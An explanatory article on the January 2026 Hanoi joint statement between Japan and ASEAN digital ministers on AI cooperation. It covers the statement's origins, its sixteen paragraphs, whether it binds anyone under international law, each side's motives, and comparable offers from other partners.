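# The January 2026 agreement between Japan and ASEAN digital ministers on AI cooperation

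## Who met in Hanoi, and what led to the agreement?

On 15 January 2026, in Hanoi, the digital ministers of Japan and the eleven-country Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI). In the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), they agreed to cooperate on AI models that respect Southeast Asian languages and cultures, on training AI developers, on AI law and on safety testing. Japan proposed the statement, according to a Jiji Press report from Hanoi, *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development*. It was the two sides' first joint statement on AI, according to a later Jiji feature published by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026).

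Yoshimasa Hayashi, Japan's Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, co-chaired the meeting with Nguyen Manh Hung, Viet Nam's Minister of Science and Technology. Hayashi's ministry (MIC) handles telecommunications policy in Japan, and the meeting replaced an older one between telecommunications ministers. Hayashi was the first full minister Japan had sent since the series took its present form in 2021. State ministers, who rank below the minister, led the delegation in 2021, 2024 and 2025, and a vice-minister led it in 2023, according to MIC's notices of those meetings, from *Result of First ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2021) to *Result of Fourth ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2025).

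Hayashi's visit to Viet Nam covered more than AI. MIC's *Results of Visit to the Socialist Republic of Viet Nam* (2026) lists meetings on AI and 5G networks with ministers from Viet Nam, Cambodia and Singapore. It also lists a signing ceremony with Cambodia's telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, with whom Hayashi also agreed to cooperate on a Khmer language model. Hayashi asked the assembled ministers to back two Japanese candidates for posts in international telecommunications bodies. Officials from Japan's Digital Agency also presented plans at the ministers' meeting for moving data safely across borders, according to the agency's *Result of JAPAN-ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting in 2026* (2026).

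The ministers adopted the Joint Statement, which both sides issued jointly. Hayashi also presented the ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026, Japan's list of projects for the year in AI, cybersecurity, mobile networks and related fields. The ASEAN ministers "welcomed" the plan, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2026).

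### How ASEAN decides, and what the meeting with Japan can do

ASEAN's members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam. Timor-Leste joined only in October 2025. The ASEAN Charter, the treaty that sets out how the bloc works, bases ASEAN decisions on consultation and consensus. A text goes forward once every government accepts it, which tends to favour general wording.

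Unlike the European Union, which can pass regulations that apply directly in every member country, ASEAN has no body that can legislate for its members. Each government decides for itself whether an agreed guideline becomes national law. For example, in their media statement from the same week in Hanoi (ASEAN, 2026), the ministers described an AI project's recommendations for the region as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each country could select what suited its priorities and level of technology.

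Japan takes part as a dialogue partner, ASEAN's term for an outside country or organisation with which it holds regular formal meetings. DT Next's *India-ASEAN Digital Work Plan 2022 approved at 2nd ASEAN Digital Ministers meet* (2022) listed eleven dialogue partners in the annual digital talks: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Dialogue partners can propose and fund projects and negotiate joint texts, but they have no say in the decisions ASEAN members take among themselves.

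MIC describes the annual session with Japan as the only one where the two sides' ministers for information and communications technology meet "to decide on initiatives and cooperation". In practice, Japan brings a one-year work plan, the ASEAN ministers approve it, and officials handle the projects. The first session, held online in January 2021, lasted forty minutes and ended with unanimous approval of that year's plan. Ministers at such a meeting can set priorities and give officials a mandate, but they cannot change any country's law.

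In the media statement, the ASEAN ministers "endorsed" their 2026 work plans with China, the United States and Russia and "welcomed" those with Japan, South Korea, India and the European Union. The difference in wording matters little, because the ministers attached no different consequence to the two words. In the Japanese text of its 2026 white paper, MIC counts the plan with Japan as approved.

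The 2026 plans with South Korea, the United States, Russia and the European Union also include AI as a named topic, and the ministers noted a new China-ASEAN centre for AI industry. Japan, however, was the only partner to obtain a separate ministerial statement on AI that week.

ASEAN's digital ministers held their sixth annual meeting in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026, and their fifth meeting with Japan took place there on the 15th. Both series began in January 2021, but a year later, under Myanmar's chairmanship, the ministers held consultations only with China and India (ASEAN, 2022). Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN's vision for "Co-Creating" AI*, a commentary on the agreement by Angeline Tan and Kei Koga, mistakenly calls the 2026 session with Japan the "6th ASEAN-Japan Digital Ministers Meeting".

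### "Co-creation" and the first plans for AI

"Co-creation" is a recurring term in the Joint Statement and the programme behind it. ASEAN and Japan formally adopted the term in December 2023, when ASEAN's leaders and Japan's then prime minister, Fumio Kishida, met in Tokyo to mark fifty years of ties and issued a Joint Vision Statement. One of its three pillars is "Partners for Co-creation of Economy and Society of the Future"; the other two concern security and exchanges between people. Before the summit, VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan to beef up AI, cybersecurity cooperation* reported that a draft plan for carrying out the vision included joint work on systems for managing and operating AI.

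Tan and Koga take the word "co-creation" seriously, reading it as an acknowledgement that both sides now have something to offer. Japan had promised Southeast Asia an equal partnership in 1977, in the policy known as the Fukuda Doctrine, but cooperation then mostly meant that Japan gave and Southeast Asia received. Several ASEAN economies have since grown enough to contribute as well.

The Hanoi documents only partly support them. Japan proposed the yearly work plans, the 2025 AI programme and the Joint Statement itself, so the initiative still comes largely from Japan. But the final statement draws heavily on ASEAN's own papers. In the passage on the safety of AI systems, the ministers list ASEAN's AI guides first and the code of conduct that Japan promotes fifth. MIC named only that code in its one-line summary of the same point in the *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026). ASEAN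 officials therefore probably helped draft the statement, though neither side has published a draft that would settle the question.

MIC's notice of the February 2023 session, *Results of ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting and Digital Senior Officials' Meeting* (2023), covers mobile networks and cybersecurity but has nothing on AI. A year later, at the session in Singapore, Japan promoted the Hiroshima AI Process while presenting its work plan for 2024, according to MIC's *Result of Third ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2024). The G7 countries had opened these talks on rules for generative AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency.

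Besides rules, Japan offered help with building the technology. In a speech in Tokyo on 23 May 2024, Kishida said Japan would work with ASEAN to train 100,000 specialists in AI and semiconductors over five years (The Star, *Japan to work with Asean to train 100,000 digital professionals*, 2024). A second plan, on large language models (LLMs), followed in July. An LLM is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. This lets it answer questions, translate and write, as ChatGPT does, but it usually performs best in languages such as English, which have plenty of text to learn from.

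Kishida's July plan addressed that imbalance. The Star's advance report, *Japan to help South-East Asia develop AI*, said Japanese developers would work with partners in Southeast Asia to train models in the local language and cultural context. They would collect text and voice recordings together and test the results, and Japan would supply graphics processors, the chips on which such models run. Kishida was to announce this on 5 July at the Asia Business Summit, a gathering of business federations in Tokyo. The Star mentioned 29 billion yen (about 180 million dollars) in aid from a Japanese programme for digital start-ups, but did not say how much, if any, would go to Southeast Asian languages.

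AI was first explicitly mentioned in a joint work plan in January 2025, when the ministers met in Thailand, as Tan and Koga note. Japan had already raised the subject in discussion the year before. The AI entry in the *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2025* (2025) contains much of what the ministers would adopt in Hanoi twelve months later. It provides for research on LLMs "in each language", with regard for cultural diversity, and for work on how to evaluate AI safety. Japan also proposed to compare its own AI guidelines and the G7 code with ASEAN's guide, and to encourage ASEAN countries to join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the G7 process. AI moved from the third of four chapters in the 2025 plan, after mobile networks and cybersecurity, to first place in the 2026 plan.

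### The Co-Creation Initiative of October 2025

The work plans lacked backing from heads of government. Sanae Takaichi, on her first foreign visit as Japan's prime minister, sought it at the ASEAN-Japan summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. She proposed an ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for AI to build "a safe, secure, and trustworthy AI ecosystem" through models, training and jointly developed applications. Many ASEAN leaders welcomed the proposal, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-ASEAN Relations* (2025).

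The more important record for the digital ministers is the chairman's statement of that summit, ASEAN (2025), in which the leaders welcome the launch of the Initiative and instruct their ministers and officials to take the partnership on AI further. They also invite Japan to work with the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, the officials who coordinate the bloc's work on AI. The Joint Statement followed less than twelve weeks later. That is a short time for a text that twelve governments had to accept, and the AI entry already in the 2025 work plan must have helped.

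Two separate items are easy to confuse with the Initiative. The first is joint research on semiconductors, which Jiji's reports link to Takaichi's proposal but the Foreign Ministry lists separately. The Initiative's outline does not mention chips. The leaders also took note of the second, an "AI Innovation and Co-Creation Roadmap", which is part of a ten-year plan for economic cooperation.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is a one-page outline with four pillars of two items each. It gives no budget or dates. Each pillar has a clear successor in the seven-part Joint Statement.

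| Pillar of the Initiative | Its two items | Where the Joint Statement continues it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Co-creation of AI solutions | A platform for tackling social problems together; projects with companies through JICA, Japan's development aid agency | Part V, co-creation of AI solutions |
| 2. Institutional development and governance | Cooperation on AI strategies, roadmaps or legislation; closer work through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Part II, governance |
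| 3. Human resource development and capacity building | Training and job matching for work in AI; cooperation on AI security, including cybersecurity | Part IV, capacity building and human resource development |
| 4. Infrastructure support | Research on AI models for local languages and cultures; a platform for integrating data | Part III, AI development and digital infrastructure |

In December 2025, after the summit, Japan's Cabinet released the AI Basic Plan, a national strategy. In Tan and Koga's summary of its international side, Japan cannot realise its AI ambitions alone, and cooperation with ASEAN and other countries of the "Global South" is integral to an AI ecosystem that respects cultural diversity. The plan made cooperation with ASEAN part of domestic AI policy a few weeks before Hayashi flew to Hanoi, while the United States and China were both extending their reach in the field,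 though it came too late to have inspired the Initiative.

The remaining three parts of the Joint Statement don't have corresponding pillars in the Initiative. Part I is a general commitment that explicitly includes strengthening the Initiative. Part VI covers privacy, bias and disinformation, and Part VII covers data flows and cybersecurity, where it overlaps slightly with the third pillar. Part III includes safety testing alongside the local-language models, but the Initiative has no item on testing. That provision more likely came from the 2025 work plan, in which Japan had already offered to cooperate on standards and methods for evaluating AI safety.

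The Hanoi Joint Statement omits three items from Kuala Lumpur: job matching, a data integration platform, and JICA's projects with companies. Instead of the platform, the ministers promise cooperation on data centres and digital networks. JICA's projects were perhaps left out because JICA answers to the Foreign Ministry and the Hanoi text came from MIC.

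## What does the joint statement say, and does it bind anyone?

The Joint Statement is a political declaration, not a treaty, so a government that ignored it would break no law, and no court could order that government to carry it out. The five-page English text opens with a preamble that lists earlier ASEAN, Japanese and United Nations documents. Sixteen numbered paragraphs under seven headings then follow the words "we hereby commit to". The last line records that the ministers adopted the text in Hanoi, and no signatures follow it.

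MIC also published a Japanese version, *安全、安心で信頼できるAIの推進に関する日ＡＳＥＡＮデジタル大臣共同声明* (2026). It mostly matches the English, but a few differences help clarify passages that are unclear in English.

### What the ministers promised

In paragraph 1, the only one under "General Commitments", the ministers promise to strengthen the Co-Creation Initiative and to expand the use of safe AI under "meaningful human oversight". They also promise to support discussions of "country-specific" AI strategies and rules.

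Paragraphs 2 to 4 concern governance. In paragraph 2, the ministers base their work on existing documents, including ASEAN's voluntary guides and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7's voluntary 2023 code for developers of advanced AI. They promise to share experience of risk-based rules, which set stricter requirements for uses of AI that could do more harm. They single out healthcare, education, finance and public administration.

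Paragraph 3 is about law, and the news coverage made it sound broader than it is. Jiji Press reported from Hanoi that the two sides had agreed to work together on "preparing related laws", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that Japan and ASEAN were going to draft a common AI law. The Malaysian agency Bernama reprinted the Jiji report, and Digital Watch's *Japan and ASEAN agree to boost AI collaboration* repeated the point in nearly the same words, so the three accounts are effectively one source.

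The ministers promised to cooperate in developing legal and regulatory frameworks "among ASEAN Member States". In English, "among" could mean one framework shared by the region or separate ones in each country. The Japanese version has "in each ASEAN country", which makes clear that the frameworks are separate, and the reference to "country-specific" frameworks in paragraph 1 is consistent with this. Japan therefore offered to help Southeast Asian governments with their own rules and did not promise to change any of its own. Jiji's phrase may come from MIC's Japanese summary, where the line on paragraph 3 mentions putting related legislation in place without specifying whose.

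In the rest of paragraph 3, the ministers say they will "organize the corresponding relationship" between Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the Hiroshima code on one side and ASEAN's two AI guides on the other. This means officials will compare the documents and record which provisions match. The purpose is interoperability, meaning that a company that meets one set of rules could show with little extra work that it meets another. The paragraph ends with cooperation on AI safety through two ASEAN bodies, the Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI) and the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

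In paragraph 4 the ministers promise to "explore potential engagement" between ASEAN countries and two international groups. One is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an association of governments linked to the OECD. The other is the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which nine of ASEAN's eleven members had already joined by the end of December 2025, according to the work plan that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented at the same meeting. Only Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not. This makes the wording odd for the second group. It may have been left over from an older draft, or the ministers may have wanted wording that fitted all eleven countries. For the nine members, the only new substance is a promise to exchange knowledge and good practice.

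Paragraph 5 is the source of the headlines about developing AI together. The ministers will cooperate towards AI models that "respect the cultures, values, and languages of the ASEAN Member States". They do not specify which languages, who would build the models, whose text would train them or who would own the result. They don't mention large language models, which MIC gives as an example in the Work Plan 2026. They also don't promise "new" models, the word Jiji used in its report, so adapting an existing one would count.

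The ministers did not define "values", the most sensitive word in the paragraph. Under the text, one government could take it to mean that a model should give accurate information about local customs and religious practice, while another could take it to mean that a model should stay within the country's limits on political speech.

The second half of paragraph 5 covers data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI systems, and the networks that connect them. The commitment here is weaker still, because the ministers agree only to "promote cooperation in order to develop" this infrastructure, not to build or pay for any of it.

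In paragraph 6, the ministers promise to "deepen ongoing collaboration" with the WG-AI on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions for comparing systems. Since the working group consists of ASEAN's own officials, this promise falls mainly on Japan. The ministers name one channel for the work, the ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing, and one product, a mapping of the Hiroshima code to ASEAN's guide on generative AI, which overlaps with the comparison in paragraph 3. They do not commit to testing any particular model, accepting each other's results or publishing them. Paragraph 7 adds cooperation on a partnership programme of the ASEAN AI Safety Network that focuses on capacity building.

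Paragraphs 8 and 9 cover skills. Paragraph 8 loosely groups technology transfer, ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, discussions on generative AI, and promotion of the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, an ASEAN treaty still under negotiation at the time. Paragraph 9 is more substantial. Japan and ASEAN will extend their existing cybersecurity training to AI and help establish "locally rooted AI ecosystems", partly through "the development of young AI developers". "Locally rooted" presumably means that a country has its own developers and companies and does not only buy services from abroad.

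The ministers give no number of trainees, age limit or curriculum, whereas in 2024 Kishida promised 100,000 specialists over five years. The cybersecurity half of paragraph 9 is firmer because a joint training centre, which dates from 2018, already exists to carry it out.

Paragraph 10, on jointly developed applications, is short and cautiously worded. The two sides will exchange experience and create solutions that "potentially contribute to addressing social challenges".

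Paragraphs 11 to 13 deal with inclusion and trust, beginning with a general promise on privacy and human-centred values. Paragraph 12 covers disinformation, copyright and discrimination in a single sentence. The ministers cite responses to disinformation as an example of responsible AI use, but they do not define disinformation or say who would identify it. On copyright, they promise to respect intellectual property while promoting transparency. They do not say whether developers may train a model on protected works without permission, which matters for anyone collecting text in Khmer or Lao. Japan and Singapore allow much of this by statute, but other countries in the group have no equally clear exception.

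In paragraph 13 the ministers encourage fair sharing of AI's benefits among all ASEAN countries and "their all generations". Instead of "generations", the Japanese version has "population groups", which is broader because it could cover poor or rural people as well as the old and the young. Neither version includes a way to measure fairness.

### Data flows

The only passage on data crossing borders comes under the last heading, "Digital Solidarity and Economic Development". In paragraph 14, the ministers reaffirm "Data Free Flow with Trust", a principle that Shinzo Abe put forward in 2019 when he was Japan's prime minister. Under this principle, data should move freely between countries as long as people and companies can rely on the receiving country to protect it. The principle was already part of the partnership. A year earlier, MIC (総務省) had listed it beside AI policy in *日ASEAN デジタルワークプラン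 2025* (2025).

The ministers added the condition that data must flow "in compliance with national laws and regulations", so a country that requires companies to store certain data at home can keep that requirement. They also promised a "balanced and harmonious approach" between moving data and protecting it, but did not specify how to balance the two.

At the same meeting, Japan's Digital Agency was more specific, with four priorities: privacy-enhancing technologies, transfers of personal data, clearer information about each country's regulations, and data governance for developing AI. Privacy-enhancing technologies let an organisation analyse data without exposing the individuals in it. ASEAN countries responded with their own measures, including model contract clauses for companies to copy into their agreements and a certification scheme for firms that send personal data abroad. ASEAN's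 officials were already promoting both tools, so the Joint Statement mostly endorses existing work on data.

The remaining two paragraphs are general. Paragraph 15 recognises cybersecurity and data protection as a basis for AI, and paragraph 16 promises innovation and a jointly created, trustworthy AI "ecosystem".

### How MIC presented the text

MIC's one-page English summary of the sixteen paragraphs, in the Work Plan 2026, is misleading in places. For paragraph 3, MIC wrote that the parties would "promote cooperation with AISI". AISI usually stands for AI Safety Institute, the name Japan gave its AI testing body in 2024, but the adopted text doesn't mention an AISI. It names the WG-AI and the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Perhaps MIC meant the body that would do the work on the Japanese side, or used the acronym loosely for safety bodies in general.

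The acronym "AISI" also appears in the Japanese summary that MIC reprinted in its annual white paper, 総務省's *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), so it was not a translator's mistake. MIC corrected other mistakes in a notice of 3 April 2026. The notice, 総務省 (2026), removed a stray comma from the Joint Statement's title and fixed some garbled wording in the Japanese work plan, but did not change "AISI".

MIC's English summary also omits Data Free Flow with Trust, keeping only digital solidarity and shared prosperity from paragraph 14. MIC seems to have cut it for brevity, not to back away from the principle, since it appears in the Japanese summary and has its own entry elsewhere in the English work plan.

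A larger difference concerns the purpose of the whole text. In the white paper, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) puts two linked "ecosystems" at the text's centre, one global and one local to each country, as it did in its January press release. The local ecosystems are in paragraph 9, but the global one is MIC's addition. The word "global" occurs in the adopted text only in the name of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, and paragraph 16 refers only to an ecosystem created by ASEAN and Japan. MIC's description suits its aim of spreading the Hiroshima process worldwide, but the ASEAN ministers did not endorse it.

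The white paper also calls this the first Japan–ASEAN joint statement in the digital field, which is true only if that field excludes cybersecurity. Ministers from the two sides issued a joint statement on cybersecurity cooperation in September 2013 (ASEAN, 2013).

### How much the wording demands

Each of the sixteen paragraphs begins with a verb in capital letters, and six begin with "cooperate". Sorting the paragraphs by opening verb gives a rough measure of how much the ministers agreed to do.

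| Opening verb | Paragraphs | The least that would keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | Some joint activity, of any size |
| Strengthen, deepen | 1, 2, 6 | More activity than before, with no stated starting point |
| Promote, encourage, explore | 4, 10, 12, 16 | A discussion, an event or a publication |
| Highlight, reaffirm, recognise | 13, 14, 15 | Adopting the text |

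Sorting by opening verb is crude, because a stronger verb can follow a weak one. Paragraph 10, for instance, opens with "encourage" but goes on to "co-create". The easiest promise to check is the comparison of the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's guides, which appears in the middle of paragraph 3 and again in paragraph 6, because officials will either have produced it or not. The extension of cybersecurity training to AI can also be checked, by looking at the courses on offer. It would be hard to show that the promise on AI models had been broken, because even a single workshop on Khmer text data would arguably be cooperation "towards" a model.

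The Joint Statement has no budget, deadline, numerical target or procedure for settling disputes, and it doesn't require anyone to report on progress. The yearly ministers' meeting partly makes up for this. In January 2026 the ASEAN ministers expressed appreciation for progress on the previous year's work plan with Japan, and they are due to meet again in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, in January 2027. Japan will probably report something there out of habit and courtesy.

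### Treaty or political declaration?

A document is binding under international law if the parties meant it to create legal rights and duties. Judges look for that intention mainly in the wording and in the circumstances in which the parties produced the text. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever they call it. International organisations can also conclude treaties, and the same test applies.

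The International Court of Justice has ruled both ways on whether such documents bind governments. In 1978 it held that a communiqué can be a treaty, but that an unsigned one issued by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey after a meeting in Brussels did not oblige Turkey to accept the case Greece had brought. In 1994 it found that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were binding because they set out commitments the governments had accepted, even though Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never intended to conclude a treaty. In 2017 it treated a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty, partly because the memorandum included a clause on its entry into force.

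The 1994 ruling gives the best argument for treating the Joint Statement as binding, since the ministers in Hanoi did write "we hereby commit to". Almost all the other evidence suggests that it is not binding. A judge could hardly determine when a country had stopped "exploring" or had cooperated too little. The statement has no clause on entry into force, duration or withdrawal. Unlike heads of government and foreign ministers, digital ministers do not automatically have the power to conclude treaties and would normally need written authority. The Japanese version has "we hereby declare the following" in place of "we hereby commit to". Neither MIC's press release nor the ASEAN ministers' media statement describes the text as legally binding or mentions ratification.

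ASEAN governments can agree on binding digital rules. On 14 November 2026 they signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, the treaty that the Joint Statement promised to promote. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, among other subjects. It replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce and takes effect 180 days after signing. Negotiations began in September 2023 and took more than three years. A short text with few firm obligations, such as the Joint Statement, is much quicker to finish.

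The new treaty's binding force is limited, because a government can accept it and still move slowly on much of what it covers. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, explained that countries that are ready can start on a project while others join later.

### Do such texts matter anyway?

Defenders of non-binding declarations usually argue that they give officials a mandate. A civil servant in Vientiane or Tokyo who wants to spend time on a joint project can point to a text that ministers have approved. In the Work Plan 2026, for example, MIC introduces its AI projects as "based on" the Joint Statement. MIC also had a political purpose. According to its white paper, it wanted to turn an initiative that Japan had launched into one that Japan and ASEAN share.

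The mandate made less difference than this suggests, however. The 2025 work plan already included much of the same AI work, so officials evidently did not need a ministerial declaration to start it.

Non-binding texts can set an agenda. When Takaichi reported on cooperation at the ASEAN-Japan summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, she still followed the three pillars of the December 2023 Joint Vision Statement, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026). Under the economic pillar she named the Co-Creation Initiative, which ASEAN countries also praised by name. The account, which draws on a summary from the prime minister's office, does not mention the January statement. This is only weak evidence that the statement lacked influence, since leaders have little reason to cite their ministers' documents. Japan and ASEAN also launched an AI Safety and Security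 Partnership in Manila, as EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) reported. AI was therefore still on the agenda ten months after the Hanoi meeting, though possibly not because of the January statement.

Japan and ASEAN have a longer record of cooperation on cybersecurity. Their officials have held a policy meeting about once a year since February 2009, and the eighteenth took place in October 2025. The joint training centre followed in 2018. This cooperation has lasted, but the ministers' 2013 statement came four years after the meetings began and five years before the centre. The statement may have helped win support for the centre, though the dates alone don't establish that. A more obvious reason the centre has lasted is its steady funding, first from a Japan-ASEAN fund and since 2023 from Japan's aid agency.

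ASEAN's experience with India is less encouraging. In October 2024, ASEAN and Indian leaders adopted a joint statement on digital transformation that covered AI, digital public infrastructure, financial technology and cybersecurity. Fifteen months later in Hanoi, the ASEAN ministers listed the themes of their 2026 work plan with India as training in information technology, a conference of regulators and the deployment of telecommunications equipment and services. AI was not among them, although some of the training may touch on it. The ministers did welcome the start of a special ASEAN-India fund for digital projects, so they had not forgotten the 2024 statement. Still, a subject in a leaders' statement can be missing from the next year's themes without anyone breaking a promise. Nothing in the Joint Statement with Japan would prevent the same from happening to local-language models or young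 developers.

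## Why did Japan propose it, and why did ASEAN countries agree?

Japan's government has been fairly open about its reasons for proposing the Joint Statement. It wants business and influence in Southeast Asia, and it wants more countries to use the AI rules it launched at the G7. The ASEAN governments' reasons are harder to establish, because most accounts of what they wanted come from Japanese officials.

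### Japan's reasons

Akio Yaita of Jiji Press set out the commercial case in the April 2026 feature that Tuoi Tre News published. About 10,000 Japanese companies operate in ASEAN countries, whose combined economy of $4 trillion should overtake Japan's in 2027. Some estimates put Southeast Asia's AI market at $17.2 billion in 2033, nearly four times its 2024 size. American and Chinese companies are investing more in the region, and Yaita concludes that Japan has to move quickly to win some of that demand.

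The 10,000 companies are a weaker reason than they seem. Yaita connects them to AI through the need for stable supply chains, but a Japanese factory in Thailand can buy an American chatbot as easily as a Japanese one, and a Khmer language model would do little for it. The factory would benefit more from trained local staff, and from AI rules close enough to Japan's that the company did not have to adapt to a different set of rules in each country.

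There is better evidence that Japan wants to sell its own AI. According to 日本時事新聞, when Japanese officials briefed ASEAN on the Co-Creation Initiative in October 2026, they also promoted "vertical AI" (systems built for a single industry) and "physical AI" (which controls robots and other machines). Japanese manufacturers are strong in robotics. Japan's plan for 2026 also includes Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from several companies' equipment, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said after the Hanoi meeting. NEC and Fujitsu sell such equipment. At a Japan-ASEAN business forum in Bangkok in July 2026, the chairman, Masuo Kuremura, named AI and digital investment as one of four priorities and called for cooperation on data centres and semiconductors, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Toward the Realization of a Sustainable and Resilient ASEAN-Japan Economic Community*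 (2026).

Japan also cares about influence. Since 2016 its governments have promoted a "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", a foreign-policy vision based on open trade and the rule of law. Many analysts see this vision as a response to China's growing power. Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, told ASEAN ministers that their bloc was "at the core" of the vision, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seeks to Strengthen Cooperation with ASEAN* (2026).

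The Joint Statement, however, does not mention Japan's vision of a Free and Open Indo-Pacific (FOIP). In the preamble, ASEAN and Japan cite only ASEAN's own equivalent, the ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific, and promise to respect "ASEAN's initiative and independence". This wording let ASEAN ministers accept Japan's proposal without seeming to join a Japanese strategy. Ten months later in Manila, Takaichi was less cautious and listed the Co-Creation Initiative next to a "FOIP Digital Corridor". ASEAN leaders also praised the corridor by name, according to the Japanese account in 日本時事新聞.

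Japan's talk of equal partnership also reflects the limits of its power. Toshihiro Kitamura, the Japanese foreign ministry's spokesman, called Japan "a major power, but not a superpower like the US or China", in Free Malaysia Today's *New Japan PM banking on Asean to co-write region's future*. He said Japan was therefore ready to work with ASEAN "at the same level". He also said a robust Japanese economy was one of the Takaichi government's most important aims, and the article predicted that AI would get more attention as a result.

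Japan's wish to spread the G7's rules has the longest record of these motives. It goes back to the 2024 session, and in its account of the Hanoi session, MIC mentioned a second in-person meeting of the Friends Group before it mentioned language models or training. Most ASEAN countries were already in that group, so Japan had little to gain from recruiting more. It needed ASEAN governments to use the G7's code, which helps explain the planned comparison with ASEAN's own guides. If the documents match, Japan can present the code as a standard that reaches well beyond the G7.

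### What ASEAN governments wanted

Hayashi told reporters that many countries, which he did not name, had stressed the importance of AI that reflects their own languages and cultures. He said they also wanted a foundation that "avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems" and had "frankly voiced concerns" on both points, according to Tuoi Tre News.

Japanese summaries of other meetings are similar. Japan's Foreign Ministry recorded ASEAN leaders' "high expectations" for digital cooperation at the October 2025 summit, and in 2026 it again reported expectations of more cooperation on AI. What these summaries include is probably accurate, but the officials who write them tend to choose remarks that flatter their own government. They also have no reason to record whether the same speakers made similar remarks to China or South Korea.

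In their own 28-paragraph *Joint Media Statement* (2026), ASEAN ministers welcomed progress in AI cooperation with Japan but did not mention languages, cultures or dependence on foreign systems. The Joint Statement does cover languages and cultures, so ASEAN ministers formally agreed with Hayashi's account on that point. Because it does not mention reliance on foreign AI, Hayashi's account is the only evidence that ministers raised this concern in Hanoi.

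He may well have been right. ASEAN ministers had a reason not to put the complaint in writing, because at the same meetings they were approving work plans with the United States and China, the main foreign suppliers.

ASEAN leaders' remarks at the October 2025 summit focused more on growth and skills. In *Intervention by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the 28th ASEAN-Japan Summit*, the Philippine president spoke of ASEAN and Japan seizing "leadership in the green and digital economies" and advancing fields such as AI. Viet Nam's prime minister asked for more cooperation on training skilled workers and applying AI to narrow development gaps, according to VietnamPlus' *PM attends 28th ASEAN–Japan Summit*.

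The strongest evidence of demand for local-language AI is that organisations in the region had already built it before Takaichi made her proposal. Singapore had Sea-Lion, Malaysia had ILMU and Indonesia had Sahabat-AI, though such models often start from a foreign base model. Cambodia has less money and fewer specialists, which helps explain why it was the first to agree on a language project with Japan.

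The agreement was non-binding, which probably mattered as much to ASEAN governments as any of these reasons. They could still buy AI from anyone, so even a modest offer of training was worth accepting.

### What the other partners offered

Japan was one of several governments that offered the region help with AI. The table compares the AI content of the 2026 plans put to the ministers in Hanoi, as ASEAN described them, with the main offers made separately from those plans in 2025 and 2026.

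| Partner | AI and related work in the Hanoi plans | Separate offer |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI and digital policy, the first of four themes | Co-Creation Initiative, October 2025; Joint Statement, January 2026 |
| China | Policy alignment, infrastructure, open source and security, with a further plan for 2026–2030 | A centre for AI industry; models that anyone can download |
| United States | AI, cloud computing and undersea cables, continued from 2025 | Export programme for complete AI packages, July 2025 |
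| South Korea | Building an AI foundation, training people and promoting AI use | AI Companionship Initiative, November 2026 |
| European Union | AI governance | Support for the first ASEAN AI Summit, 2025 |

Russia's plan also listed AI, first among four areas, but the ministers named no AI project with Russia.

During 2025, governments in the region saw how quickly the United States could change its terms for AI exports. In January the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted eighteen close partners, including Japan but no ASEAN member. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. On 23 July Donald Trump signed an executive order to promote "full-stack" exports, in which American companies sell chips, data systems, models, security and applications together, with help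 from government loans and guarantees. A country that buys such a package gets a working system quickly, but it becomes harder to replace one part with a competitor's product.

In Hanoi, the ASEAN ministers acknowledged the "significant potential" of AI driven by America's public-private partnership, but they named no project connected to it. Most of what America offers the region comes through companies. For example, Amazon's cloud business opened data centres in Thailand in January 2025 as part of a planned investment of more than $5 billion.

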